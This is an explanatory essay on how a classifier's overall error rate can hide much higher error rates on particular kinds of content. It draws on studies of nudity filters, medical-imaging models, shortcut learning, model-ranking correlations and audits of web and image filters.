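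Even on a shared test set, the filter with the lowest overall error rate can be a worse choice for some categories. Suppose 80% of the harmless pictures in the test are landscapes and 20% show food. Filter C flags 1% of the landscapes and 30% of the food, for an overall rate of 6.8%. Filter D flags 6% and 12%, for an overall rate of 7.2%. C has the lower overall rate, but a cookery magazine would get two and a half times as many false alarms from C as from D. Only tests of real classifiers can show how often overall and category rankings disagree in this way.

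### One threshold for different kinds of content

Category error rates often differ because a classifier gives different scores to harmless items of different kinds, but the same threshold applies to all of them. Suppose the scores of harmless landscapes follow a bell curve centred on 0.2 and those of harmless food pictures follow one centred on 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each category's false positive rate is the share of its curve above the threshold.

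| Threshold | Landscapes flagged | Food flagged | Food rate divided by landscape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 50% | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.13% | 16% | 118 |
| 0.6 | 0.003% | 2.3% | about 720 |

Raising the threshold reduces false positives on both landscapes and food, but it widens the ratio between the two rates. A bell curve thins out more steeply towards its end, so false positives on landscapes fall by a larger proportion and food accounts for a growing share of the remaining errors. Real scores may not follow bell curves, in which case the pattern could differ. Two categories with the same average score can also have different false positive rates if one category's scores are more spread out.

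The filter's operator could give each category its own threshold. With thresholds of 0.43 for landscapes and 0.63 for food, both would have a false positive rate of about 1%. But someone would have to sort the pictures by category before filtering them, and the filter would miss more nudes among the food pictures. If the scores of those nudes follow a bell curve centred on 0.7 with the same standard deviation, the filter misses 2.3% of them at a threshold of 0.5 and about 25% at 0.63.

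A better score doesn't necessarily remove the difference. A score is calibrated if it matches the real frequencies, so 60% of the photographs that score 0.6 show nudity, for example. Suppose a filter scores 1,000 studio portraits and 1,000 distant beach scenes, and its scores are calibrated within each category. Of the portraits, 900 score 0 and 100 score 1. Of the beach scenes, 500 score 0 and the other 500 are ambiguous and score 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter makes no mistakes on the portraits. It flags all 500 ambiguous beach scenes, 200 of which are harmless, so its false positive rate on beach scenes is 29% (200 of the 700 harmless beach scenes).

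In this example, the filter has a higher error rate on beach scenes because those pictures contain less information about the correct answer. Pfohl and colleagues conclude more generally that even the best possible model normally performs differently across groups when the groups' data differ, and that a larger training set doesn't change this. A gap between categories therefore doesn't prove that the maker did a poor job, but it matters just as much to the people whose beach photographs get flagged.

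### What a flag is worth

For a moderator who reviews flagged pictures, the important figure is the precision, which depends on the base rate b, the detection rate d (the share of nudes that the filter catches) and the false positive rate f:

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

All three can differ between categories. The table below applies Forsyth and Fleck's detection rate of 42.7% to 100,000 pictures, of which 1% are nudes. In each row, the filter catches 427 of the 1,000 nudes, and only the false positive rate changes.

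| False positive rate | Harmless pictures flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (controls outside the 19 worst albums) | 2,277 | 15.8% |
| 4.2% (all controls) | 4,158 | 9.3% |
| 60% (desserts) | 59,400 | 0.7% |

The last row might describe a cookery forum where 1% of the uploads are nudes and the rest resemble the dessert album. Its figures hold only if the program would catch 42.7% of the nudes there too, which nobody has tested. In that case, only 0.7% of the flagged pictures would be nudes, compared with 1.4% of the unflagged ones, so a moderator would find more nudes per hundred pictures by checking those the program had not flagged.

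Because nobody could predict the base rate in real use, Forsyth and Fleck preferred to report a "response ratio", the share of nudes flagged divided by the share of controls flagged. Theirs was about 10, which means that a flag multiplies the odds that a picture is a nude by roughly ten. The ratio doesn't depend on the base rate, but it does depend on the mix of controls. If the controls were all desserts, the ratio would be 0.7, and a flag would lower the odds that a picture is a nude.

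Base rates also differ between categories, so a seller who has equalized the error rates can't promise that a flag is equally likely to be correct in each category.

### Guarantees for every subgroup

A cautious buyer might want a guarantee that covers every category, including any that nobody thought to test. Statisticians have studied the limits of such guarantees for a related task, predicting a range that will contain an unknown number. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 points. The doctor wants such statements to be right 95% of the time.

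Split conformal prediction can achieve this on average over all patients. It assumes nothing about how age, symptoms and outcomes are related, only that past patients are comparable to future ones. The method fits a prediction model to half of the past data and measures the model's errors on the other half. It then makes each range wide enough to have covered about 95% of those errors. But Barber and colleagues note that the doctor's statements could still be wrong for every patient under 25, provided they were right more than 95% of the time for older patients.

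Earlier work showed that a useful guarantee for each individual patient is impossible without assumptions, because the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average. Barber and colleagues asked for a weaker guarantee of 95% accuracy in every subgroup that contains at least a tenth of the patients. A crude way to get it is to choose an overall error rate e that makes the ceiling e/s equal 5%. If the ranges are wrong for at most 0.5% of all patients, they are wrong for at most 0.5% / 0.1 = 5% of any such subgroup. But ranges that are right for 99.5% of all patients have to be much wider.

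Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better than this if it has to work for all subgroups of that size and for any data with continuously varying characteristics. A finite set of past patients leaves gaps, and without an assumption that similar patients have similar outcomes, the predictions could fail for a group in those gaps. The theorem is about prediction ranges and doesn't directly cover a classifier's false positive rate. Still, a buyer who wants protection for every conceivable category faces a similar obstacle, because any deterministic classifier that makes errors is always wrong on some group of items.

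A much stronger guarantee is possible when the doctor fixes the groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35. Split conformal prediction can then set the width of each group's range from that group's past errors. The guarantee holds within each group, though small groups may have too little data for a useful range. Barber and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups by giving each patient the widest range that any of the patient's groups requires. They show that this works well if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. If the groups are so varied that they can pick out almost any combination of patients, the crude method is again about the best available.

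For classifiers that give each item a probability, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) describes a similar approach called multicalibration, which requires scores to be approximately calibrated within every category in a chosen collection as well as overall. The paper proves that this can be done efficiently for any collection of large categories, with a model only slightly more complex than the description of the categories. Multicalibration makes a score of 0.6 mean roughly the same thing for beach scenes as for studio portraits, but it doesn't equalise error rates. In the beach and studio example, the scores are already calibrated in both categories, but the false positive rates are still 29% and 0%.

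## Experiments on trained classifiers

Forsyth and Fleck wrote their program's rules by hand, so a classifier that learns from examples might not have the same trouble with desserts. Researchers have tested trained classifiers in two ways. One is to add finer labels to a single model's test set and compare the error rate in each category with the overall rate. The other is to train hundreds or thousands of models and check whether those with the best overall scores also do best on a particular part of the data.

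Many of these experiments use medical images, and doctors knew about the underlying problem long before they had image classifiers.

### The same medical test on different patients

Doctors describe a diagnostic test by its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Sensitivity is 100% minus the false negative rate, and specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate. Neither formula depends on how common the disease is, but sensitivity and specificity are not necessarily fixed properties of the test.

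In 1978 the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein reviewed why many promising diagnostic tests had later proved disappointing. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that doctors had hoped would reveal bowel cancer. The choice of patients in the early studies was part of the problem. Sick and healthy people are easier to tell apart when all the sick people have advanced disease and everyone else is in good health. Including early cases in the sick group can lower a test's sensitivity, and including people with similar illnesses in the other group can lower its specificity.

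The mix of patients matters here just as the mix of photographs does for a nudity filter. A test that detects 95% of advanced cancers and 50% of early ones has a sensitivity of 90.5% if nine in ten patients have advanced cancer, but 54.5% if nine in ten have early cancer. In a 2002 article, Stephanie Mulherin and William Miller considered whether to call this variation between subgroups "spectrum bias" or "spectrum effect". "Spectrum effect" fits better when the study was sound and the test works better on some patients than on others.

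### One model, finer labels

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) looked for the same effect in trained image classifiers and compared it to the spectrum effect. Hidden stratification means that a class contains unlabelled groups that can affect a model's performance. "Lung cancer", for example, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. The researchers tested models on one collection of everyday pictures and three collections of X-rays.

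CIFAR-100 is a standard collection of 60,000 everyday images in 20 broad classes. Each broad class contains five finer classes of equal size, such as dolphins within marine mammals. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a neural network on the broad labels only, then measured its accuracy on each finer class. Most broad classes had at least one finer class with much lower accuracy than the broad class as a whole, and the largest gap was over 30 percentage points.

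Small groups differ by chance, which could explain some of this variation. To check, the researchers shuffled the finer labels at random within each broad class and repeated the calculation. The variance between groups fell by an average of 66%, so chance alone could produce about a third of the original variance. The rest came from real differences between kinds of picture.

A radiologist added the finer labels to the X-rays. One collection was of pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, on which an earlier team had trained a model to find hip fractures. The model missed 1.9% of the fractures overall.

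| Fractures | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 1.9% |
| *By location* | | |
| Just below the head of the thigh bone | 169 | 1.3% |
| Neck of the thigh bone ("cervical") | 81 | 8.9% |
| Between the bony knobs at the top of the thigh bone | 319 | 0.3% |
| Below those knobs | 29 | 4.3% |
| *By appearance* | | |
| Subtle | 38 | 10.0% |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 1.7% |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 0.0% |
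| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.4% |

The miss rates for cervical and subtle fractures were about five times the overall rate, and both differences were statistically significant. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but, by the table's percentages, about 7 of the roughly 12 misses. Even if every miss had been a cervical fracture, the overall miss rate of 1.9% would have meant a cervical miss rate of about 15% (1.9% divided by 13%). The overall rate was therefore low enough to rule out a cervical miss rate of 30%, but not the actual 8.9%.

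The second X-ray collection, MURA, shows shoulders, arms and hands and has only two labels, "normal" and "abnormal". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a model on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. At a threshold where it flagged half of the normal cases as abnormal, it missed 7% of abnormal cases overall. It missed 0% of cases with implanted metal, 11% of those with fractures and 20% of those with degenerative joint disease.

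Metal was the rarest of the three, so rarity alone doesn't make a category hard. Metal is very bright on an X-ray, while joint wear is subtle. The original labels for joint wear were also unreliable. They marked only 60% of cases as abnormal, perhaps because radiologists often don't bother to mention it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the gap in performance harmless in practice because joint wear is rarely an important or unexpected finding.

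### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Their third X-ray example is more worrying. It uses CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. One of these is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out.

A radiologist reviewed an existing model's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it had missed had no chest drain. The dataset had no label for drains, so the radiologist added one to every relevant image in the test set. About 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain.

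The team compared the two groups mainly by AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | All | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for pneumothorax | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Missed, at a threshold that wrongly flags half of the other images | 6% | 1% | 15% |

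Precision also differed. When the model flagged an image with a drain, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for images without one.

A drain is easy to see and usually means that a doctor has already found the collapsed lung (pneumothorax). An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, but patients with drains are in little danger from a missed diagnosis. The overall score mostly reflected these patients, who needed the model least. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a regulator could approve such a model on its overall result, because the test images are a fair sample of the hospital's pneumothorax patients.

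Small, untreated collapses are also harder for radiologists to see. The drain itself may therefore account for only part of the gap.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, notes that models sometimes fail on groups that developers' records don't identify. A breakdown by age or sex would probably not have revealed the drains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that errors can result from properties of the image signal, which hospital records don't include.

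Whether a tester finds a gap can depend on which categories they compare. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined models that detect retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in eye photographs. The false negative rate differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80, but by only 3 points between the sexes. On photographs of skin, the gaps by age and sex were both below 2 points. The overall rate was a reasonable guide to the rate for some of these groups, but testers would have had to measure each group to know which ones.

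### How training on the average produces these gaps

Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its average error on labelled examples. Each example counts equally, so a category influences the result in proportion to its size. If 1% of the training pictures are desserts and the rest are landscapes, getting every dessert wrong adds as much to the average error as getting one landscape in 99 wrong.

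This becomes a problem when what helps on common content hurts on rare content. *No Subclass Left Behind* uses a set of bird pictures called Waterbirds, in which the model has to separate land birds from water birds. In 95% of the training pictures the background matches the bird, with land birds on land and water birds on water. Imagine two simple rules on 1,000 such pictures:

- A rule that looks only at the background gets 950 right and all 50 mismatched pictures wrong, for an accuracy of 95%.
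- A rule that looks only at the bird, and is right 94% of the time on any background, gets 940 right.

Training to minimize average error favors the rule that classifies birds by background, even though it misclassifies every land bird by a lake. The background is a shortcut, a feature that goes with the correct label in most of the data but has no necessary connection to it. The rule also has a low overall error rate on a test set with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, so that rate doesn't reveal the problem.

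Real models use both the bird and the background, so they make fewer errors on the rare pictures than the first rule does. With standard training, accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% overall and 63.3% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

Rarity in the training data can lower a classifier's accuracy on a kind of content even when there is no obvious shortcut for it to learn. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed three quarters of the dolphins from the CIFAR-100 training pictures and retrained the network. Its accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while its accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. When they did the same with mountains, accuracy fell by 19 points on mountains and by 5 points on the broad class that contains them. Giving a quarter of the mountains wrong labels had almost the same effect. These experiments are stronger evidence about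 causes than the X-ray comparisons, because the researchers changed only the training data.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Hidden Stratification*, explain the effect of rarity with a diagram. Each of two classes has one large group and one small group, and the model separates the classes with a straight line. The line that best separates the two large groups runs diagonally and leaves both small groups on the wrong side. A horizontal line would put all four groups mostly on the correct side, but training to minimise average error does little to favour it. They prove that in a similar example, accuracy on the small groups falls towards zero as those groups become rarer. A method that minimises the error of the worst group keeps accuracy on that group close to 100%.

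The same comparison on real photographs shows a drawback of average training. The classifiers labeled faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as blond or not blond. Only 6% of the blond people were men.

| Training goal | Accuracy on all faces | Accuracy on blond men |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 95.7% | 40.3% |
| Lowest error in the worst group | 92.8% | 89.3% |

With standard training, the model missed about 60% of blond men. Training for the worst group lowered overall accuracy by 3 points but raised accuracy on blond men by 49 points. A customer who compared the two models by overall accuracy would have picked the one with standard training. However, training for the worst group requires group labels in the training data, which often don't exist.

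### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Sohoni and colleagues found a shortcut in a real medical dataset, the ISIC photographs of skin lesions, which the model must classify as malignant or benign. A brightly coloured patch is visible in 48% of the benign photographs. The patch carries no information about the biology of the lesion, but a model that treats it as a sign of a benign lesion can classify those photographs correctly without examining the skin.

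The model's AUC was 0.957 on all the photographs and 0.922 on those without a patch. About half of the pictures without a patch showed lesions that a doctor could diagnose only with a biopsy, which are the cases where a doctor would most want help. On these the AUC was 0.875. The model therefore put about 4% of pairs of malignant and benign pictures in the wrong order overall, and about 12% of such pairs among the lesions that needed a biopsy.

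Using one threshold for all photographs would make this worse. *No Subclass Left Behind* warns that if a clinic sets the threshold to catch a certain share of cancers overall, the model will catch a substantially smaller share of the cancers in the biopsy group.

Training for the worst group, which had worked well for blond men, did not improve the AUC on the biopsy group, which stayed at 0.875. This suggests that the lesions were hard to classify from a photograph, whatever the training method, and that the patches had mainly inflated the overall score. The result seems to fit Pfohl and colleagues' conclusion that even the best possible model can perform differently across groups. Better training may therefore close a gap that comes from neglect of a rare group, but it may not close one that comes from the difficulty of the pictures.

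Some shortcuts are invisible to anyone who looks at the pictures. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes 11,223 eye photographs pooled from several sources. All the photographs of diabetic retinopathy came from a source that stored images 1,024 pixels wide, while the photographs in the six other classes came from sources that used 512 pixels. A rule that identified diabetic retinopathy by image width alone was right for all but two of the photographs. That rule would not work in a clinic where every camera has the same resolution.

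### Accuracy on the line

These studies compare a single model's overall score with its score on a category of content. A buyer who only has to rank models has good evidence that the one with the better overall score is often better on other content too.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on one dataset and tested each on fresh data from the same source (in-distribution) and on data from a different source (out-of-distribution). They tested more than 3,000 models, from simple methods that look up the most similar training picture to large neural networks.

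When they plotted each model's two accuracies against each other, the points often lay close to a straight line. They first used the probit transform to stretch both scales near 0% and 100%, because a rise from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while a rise from 50% to 51% cuts them by only 2%. In the table, R² measures how well a straight line fits, and 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | Second test | Models | R² |
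|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday pictures (CIFAR-10) | New pictures collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Everyday pictures (ImageNet) | New pictures collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region only | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

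The satellite result is the most relevant to content categories because its second score is each model's accuracy in its worst region of the world. Even this score followed the line.

The line usually ran below the diagonal, meaning that models did worse on the new data but kept their order. A model's first score was therefore a poor estimate of its second, but comparing two models' first scores was a very good guide to which would have the higher second score. If the stretched scores follow a two-dimensional bell curve, an R² of 0.997 means that whichever of two randomly chosen models does better on the first test also does better on the second about 98% of the time.

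That percentage overstates what a buyer can expect. The 1,060 models ranged from crude to excellent, which made them easy to rank. A buyer usually chooses among good models with similar scores, where small departures from the line can reverse their ranking.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified account of why a line appears. Suppose each of two classes forms a round cloud of points, and each classifier draws a straight boundary between the clouds. Its accuracy depends on how far apart their centres are, measured across its boundary, compared with how spread out the points are. If the new data bring the centres closer together by the same proportion for every classifier, every stretched accuracy shrinks by the same factor. A factor of 0.7, which they used in a simulation, has these effects:

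| Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on new data | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 10% to 18.5% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 5% to 12.5% |
| 99% | 94.8% | 1% to 5.2% |

The order of the models stays the same, but the error rate rises by a factor of about 1.9 for the weakest and five for the strongest. Advertised error rates near zero would be the least reliable in this model.

The calculation assumes that the change in the data has no particular connection with what the classifiers learned. Content that resembles what a classifier is trained to detect, as desserts resembled bodies, could break this assumption.

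Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. R² fell to 0.44 when they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures, but was 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. They also tested models on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides in which models look for tumours, using slides from a hospital that had supplied no training slides. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on slides from the new hospital.

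### Curves between common and rare content

In most of those experiments, the second test was itself a mixture of different kinds of content. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy on each kind separately. For each of six image datasets, they trained 500 models on a mix dominated by one kind of picture, typically 90% majority and 10% minority. They then plotted the models' accuracy on the majority kind against their accuracy on the minority kind.

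The points formed a curve, which they call a "moon shape". Its form depended on whether the training data contained a shortcut. In three of the datasets, one group was rare but there was no shortcut. The curve for these datasets was slight and became a straight line after the probit transform. Models with higher overall accuracy also tended to do better on the rare group, as Miller and colleagues would have predicted.

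The other three datasets contained a shortcut. In one of them, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so outdoor cats and indoor dogs formed the minority. In all three, the relation stayed curved after the transform. Over part of the range, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority, and the relation became positive only beyond a certain point.

The overall score can hide such a decline because it depends mostly on the majority. For the same reason, the invented filter C beat filter D overall despite giving far more false alarms on food.

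To test whether the shortcut was responsible, Liang and colleagues varied its strength in a set of 10,000 training pictures of birds, horses, cars and planes. Classifiers had to separate things that fly from things that stay on the ground, and could use whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle as a shortcut. The researchers changed only the correlation between flying and being an animal or a vehicle, keeping the number of pictures in each class and the numbers of animals and vehicles fixed. The relation curved more as this correlation grew stronger.

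These results are consistent with accuracy on the line for many datasets and explain some of its failures. They also show the risk of predicting accuracy on a new mix by fitting a line to a few known results. Liang and colleagues warn that this can overestimate accuracy when the training data contain shortcuts.

### A search for pictures that better models get wrong

Liang and colleagues knew in advance which pictures belonged to the minority. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for groups on which the line fails without using any labels for them. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

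1. Train many different models on the same data and measure each one's accuracy on fresh data from the same sources.
2. Run every model on every item in a test set from a new source, and record in a large grid which answers are right.
3. Choose a subset size, such as 5,000 items. Look for the 5,000 on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with the models' accuracy on familiar data.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

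A correlation of 1 means that the two accuracies rise together in a straight line, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Step 3 has too many possible subsets to try them all, so the program gives each item a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to lower the correlation, with a penalty that keeps their total near the chosen size. Most weights end up close to 0 or 1.

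Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. They tested the models on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection, which came from a single institution. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the first four collections and their accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. When only a subset of 55,000 images (77%) from the fifth collection was counted, the correlation was −0.60. An appendix to the paper gives −0.46 for the same subset size, with a standard error of 0.14, so the exact strength of the correlation is uncertain, but both figures are negative.

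Under the same bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.86 means that whichever of two models is better on familiar X-rays is also better on the whole new collection about 83% of the time. On the selected subset, it would be better only 30–35% of the time, so a hospital whose patients resembled that subset would do better to pick the model with the lower score on familiar X-rays. The full result can still be positive because it averages over all the images, and the higher-scoring models do well enough on the other 16,433 to outweigh their worse results on the 55,000 in the subset.

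Subset sizes varied greatly between datasets. The table gives the largest subset the team found for each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, using figures from the appendix. The last two columns give the correlations on comparison subsets of the same size.

| Test set | All items | Largest negative subset (share) | Selected | Random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
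| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

Among the sketches, the search found only a small subset with a barely negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues say such a subset may be too small or noisy to be informative. A higher overall score was a fairly reliable sign of better performance on most of the sketches.

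### Would any search have found something?

A program that searches tens of thousands of images for groups with high error rates will usually find some, just as anyone can collect a classifier's mistakes and call them a category. Salaudeen and colleagues made several checks to guard against this.

Random subsets had almost the same positive correlation as the full collection, except when they were very small, so taking fewer images doesn't by itself reverse the relation. But the random subsets weren't chosen by a search, so comparing them with the selected ones can't rule out that the search merely found a reversal that arose by chance.

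Their second check was to select the images that models most often got wrong. If the search had simply picked difficult or wrongly labelled images, these should have produced similar correlations. They report values near zero, but the details are less tidy. For up to 1,000 X-rays the correlation was exactly zero, presumably because every model got all of them wrong and there were no differences left to correlate. At 55,000 it was 0.84, because a subset that large includes most of the collection. The sizes in between are more useful:

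| Number of X-rays | Selected by OODSelect | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.98 | −0.40 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.80 |

Difficulty may account for part of the negative relation in the smaller subsets. It can't account for the results at 30,000 and 50,000.

In the strongest check, the team searched for subsets with 60% of the models, chose the best settings with another 20% and calculated the correlations above on the remaining 20%. If the subsets had only reflected chance patterns in the first group of models, the negative correlation should have disappeared in the last. The team also searched with one type of neural network design and tested on another. The correlation on the chest X-rays became weaker but stayed negative.

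This rules out luck with particular models, but the search and the test used the same images, so a fresh batch of X-rays from the same hospital might contain a smaller share of such cases. It is also unclear whether the selected images form a category a doctor would recognise. A label for miscellaneous conditions of the lining around the lungs applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, a real but modest difference. When the team asked AI models to describe the subsets of everyday pictures, the answers were inconsistent.

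A few unusually good or bad models can strongly affect the correlations in the tables. Rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is less sensitive to them and more relevant to a buyer choosing between models. Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions are the same with either measure, and the rank correlations for the X-rays, comments, wildlife, everyday objects and hospital 4 are negative at the sizes in the table. But their appendix gives positive values for hospital 5 (0.28) and the sketches (0.35). Another hospital 5 subset, with 15,000 slides (a tenth of the total), had a rank correlation of −0.71.

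A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy differs between models. If accuracy on the selected images declines steadily from the weakest models overall to the best, the correlation can be close to −1 whether the total drop is 20 points or half a point. A buyer would need the accuracies themselves to know whether choosing the wrong model matters.

Most of the models were conventional image classifiers, and those for online comments were older language models such as BERT and GPT-2. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together and can sort images into classes without special training for the task. These models' accuracies on the selected images correlated positively with their accuracies on the familiar data, with correlations from 0.62 for everyday objects to 1.00 for tumour slides. The subsets that reversed the ranking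 of conventional classifiers therefore did not reverse the ranking of vision-language models. The team doesn't take this as proof that vision-language models avoid shortcuts, because these models were not trained specifically on the familiar data. Their training data may have included neither set of images or, since the collections are public, both.

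## Audits of web, image and speech filters

Researchers trained most of the models in those experiments specifically to test them. Outsiders have also audited filters that schools, websites and image generators used. Auditors often can't see a filter's rules or training data, so they send it items with known labels and record which ones it blocks.

### Pornography filters and health information

The Children's Internet Protection Act, a US law passed in December 2000, required schools and libraries that took certain federal funds to install filters. Many people worried that the filters would block medical information along with pornography. *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, by Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, measured how often this happened. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health charity, funded the study, and the medical journal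 JAMA published it in December 2002.

The team collected websites by imitating teenagers' searches. According to a summary on the health site EmpowHER, they watched 12 teenagers make 69 health searches. They then chose 24 common health terms, on subjects from diabetes and breast cancer to birth control and abortion, and six terms for pornography. They entered all 30 into six search engines, which returned 3,987 different sites. Two raters judged that 2,467 of these gave health information, 516 were pornographic and 1,004 were neither. The team also tested 586 health sites that web directories recommended to teenagers.

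The researchers tested seven filters, six used in schools and libraries and one for home use, at two or three settings each. The least restrictive setting was meant to block only pornography. The intermediate setting added subjects such as nudity, illegal drugs and weapons, and the most restrictive added everything a school or library might want to block.

The table gives averages across filters. The last column covers non-pornographic results of searches for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". Its figures come from *Internet Filters* (Heins, Cho and Feldman, 2006), a review of filter tests, and *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (PBS NewsHour, 2002).

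| Setting | Pornography blocked | All health sites blocked | Results for the three terms blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% | about 10% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% | 20–27% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% | 50–60% |

Per 1,000 sites of each kind, the most restrictive setting blocked 40 more pornographic sites, 226 more health sites and at least 400 more results for the three terms than the least restrictive setting did. Richardson and colleagues concluded that the setting mattered more than the brand. At the least restrictive setting, the seven products differed only slightly, blocking between 0.6% and 2.3% of health sites.

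The overall rate was least informative at the least restrictive setting, where it was lowest. At that setting, the filters blocked results for the three terms about seven times as often as health sites in general, compared with a little over twice as often at the most restrictive setting. In the earlier example, a higher threshold similarly widened the ratio between false positives on food and on landscapes. The cause may differ here, though, because the stricter settings added new subjects to block rather than just moving a threshold.

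The filters' error rates varied within a single subject. The Associated Press report *Net Filters Can Block Health Sites*, published by Government Technology, notes that the filters blocked more sites for "safe sex" and "condoms" than for "birth control" and "herpes". All four terms concern sexual health, so an average for that subject would have hidden the difference. Different filters also blocked different sites. According to The Communication Initiative's *Digital Pulse*, filters at the least restrictive setting blocked about 9% of safe-sex sites on average, but 33% were blocked by at least one filter.

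Both supporters and critics of filtering found support in these results. Victoria Rideout of the Kaiser Family Foundation, who co-wrote the study, said that a little filtering was probably fine, which is consistent with the 1.4% rate at the least restrictive setting. But few pupils seem to have had that setting. *Internet Filters Block Many Useful Sites, Study Finds* (Schwartz, 2002) reports that the researchers telephoned 20 school districts and library systems, and that only one of the school systems used it. Heins and colleagues add that even 1.4% could mean thousands of health sites, and that one of them may be the only source of the information somebody needs. The researchers did not check whether blocked sites had good substitutes.

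### Women, men and everyday photographs

Image filters have changed a great deal since Forsyth and Fleck's hand-written rules. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three that developers had used to remove "not safe for work" (NSFW) pictures:

- NSFW-CNN is a neural network that learned from pictures collected online. Researchers used it to clean RedCaps, a collection of captioned images.
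- CLIP-classifier adds a small trained network to CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as comparable lists of numbers. The organisation LAION offered it to users of its collection of five billion captioned images.
- CLIP-distance uses CLIP to compare each picture with 17 undisclosed concepts. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with it as a safety check that blacks out whatever it flags.

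Leu and colleagues used two image collections that other researchers had already labeled with the apparent gender and skin tone of the people shown. GCC contains captioned pictures from the web, and MSCOCO contains everyday scenes. For comparison, they added 11,685 photographs without people. They treated every picture as safe, so they counted every flag as a false positive.

| Pictures flagged | NSFW-CNN | CLIP-classifier | CLIP-distance |
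|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| GCC, all | 0.6% | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| GCC, women | 1.2% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| GCC, men | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| MSCOCO, all | 0.4% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| MSCOCO, women | 0.8% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| MSCOCO, men | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

(The paper prints 0.397% for NSFW-CNN on pictures without people, but its count of 10 flags gives 0.1%.)

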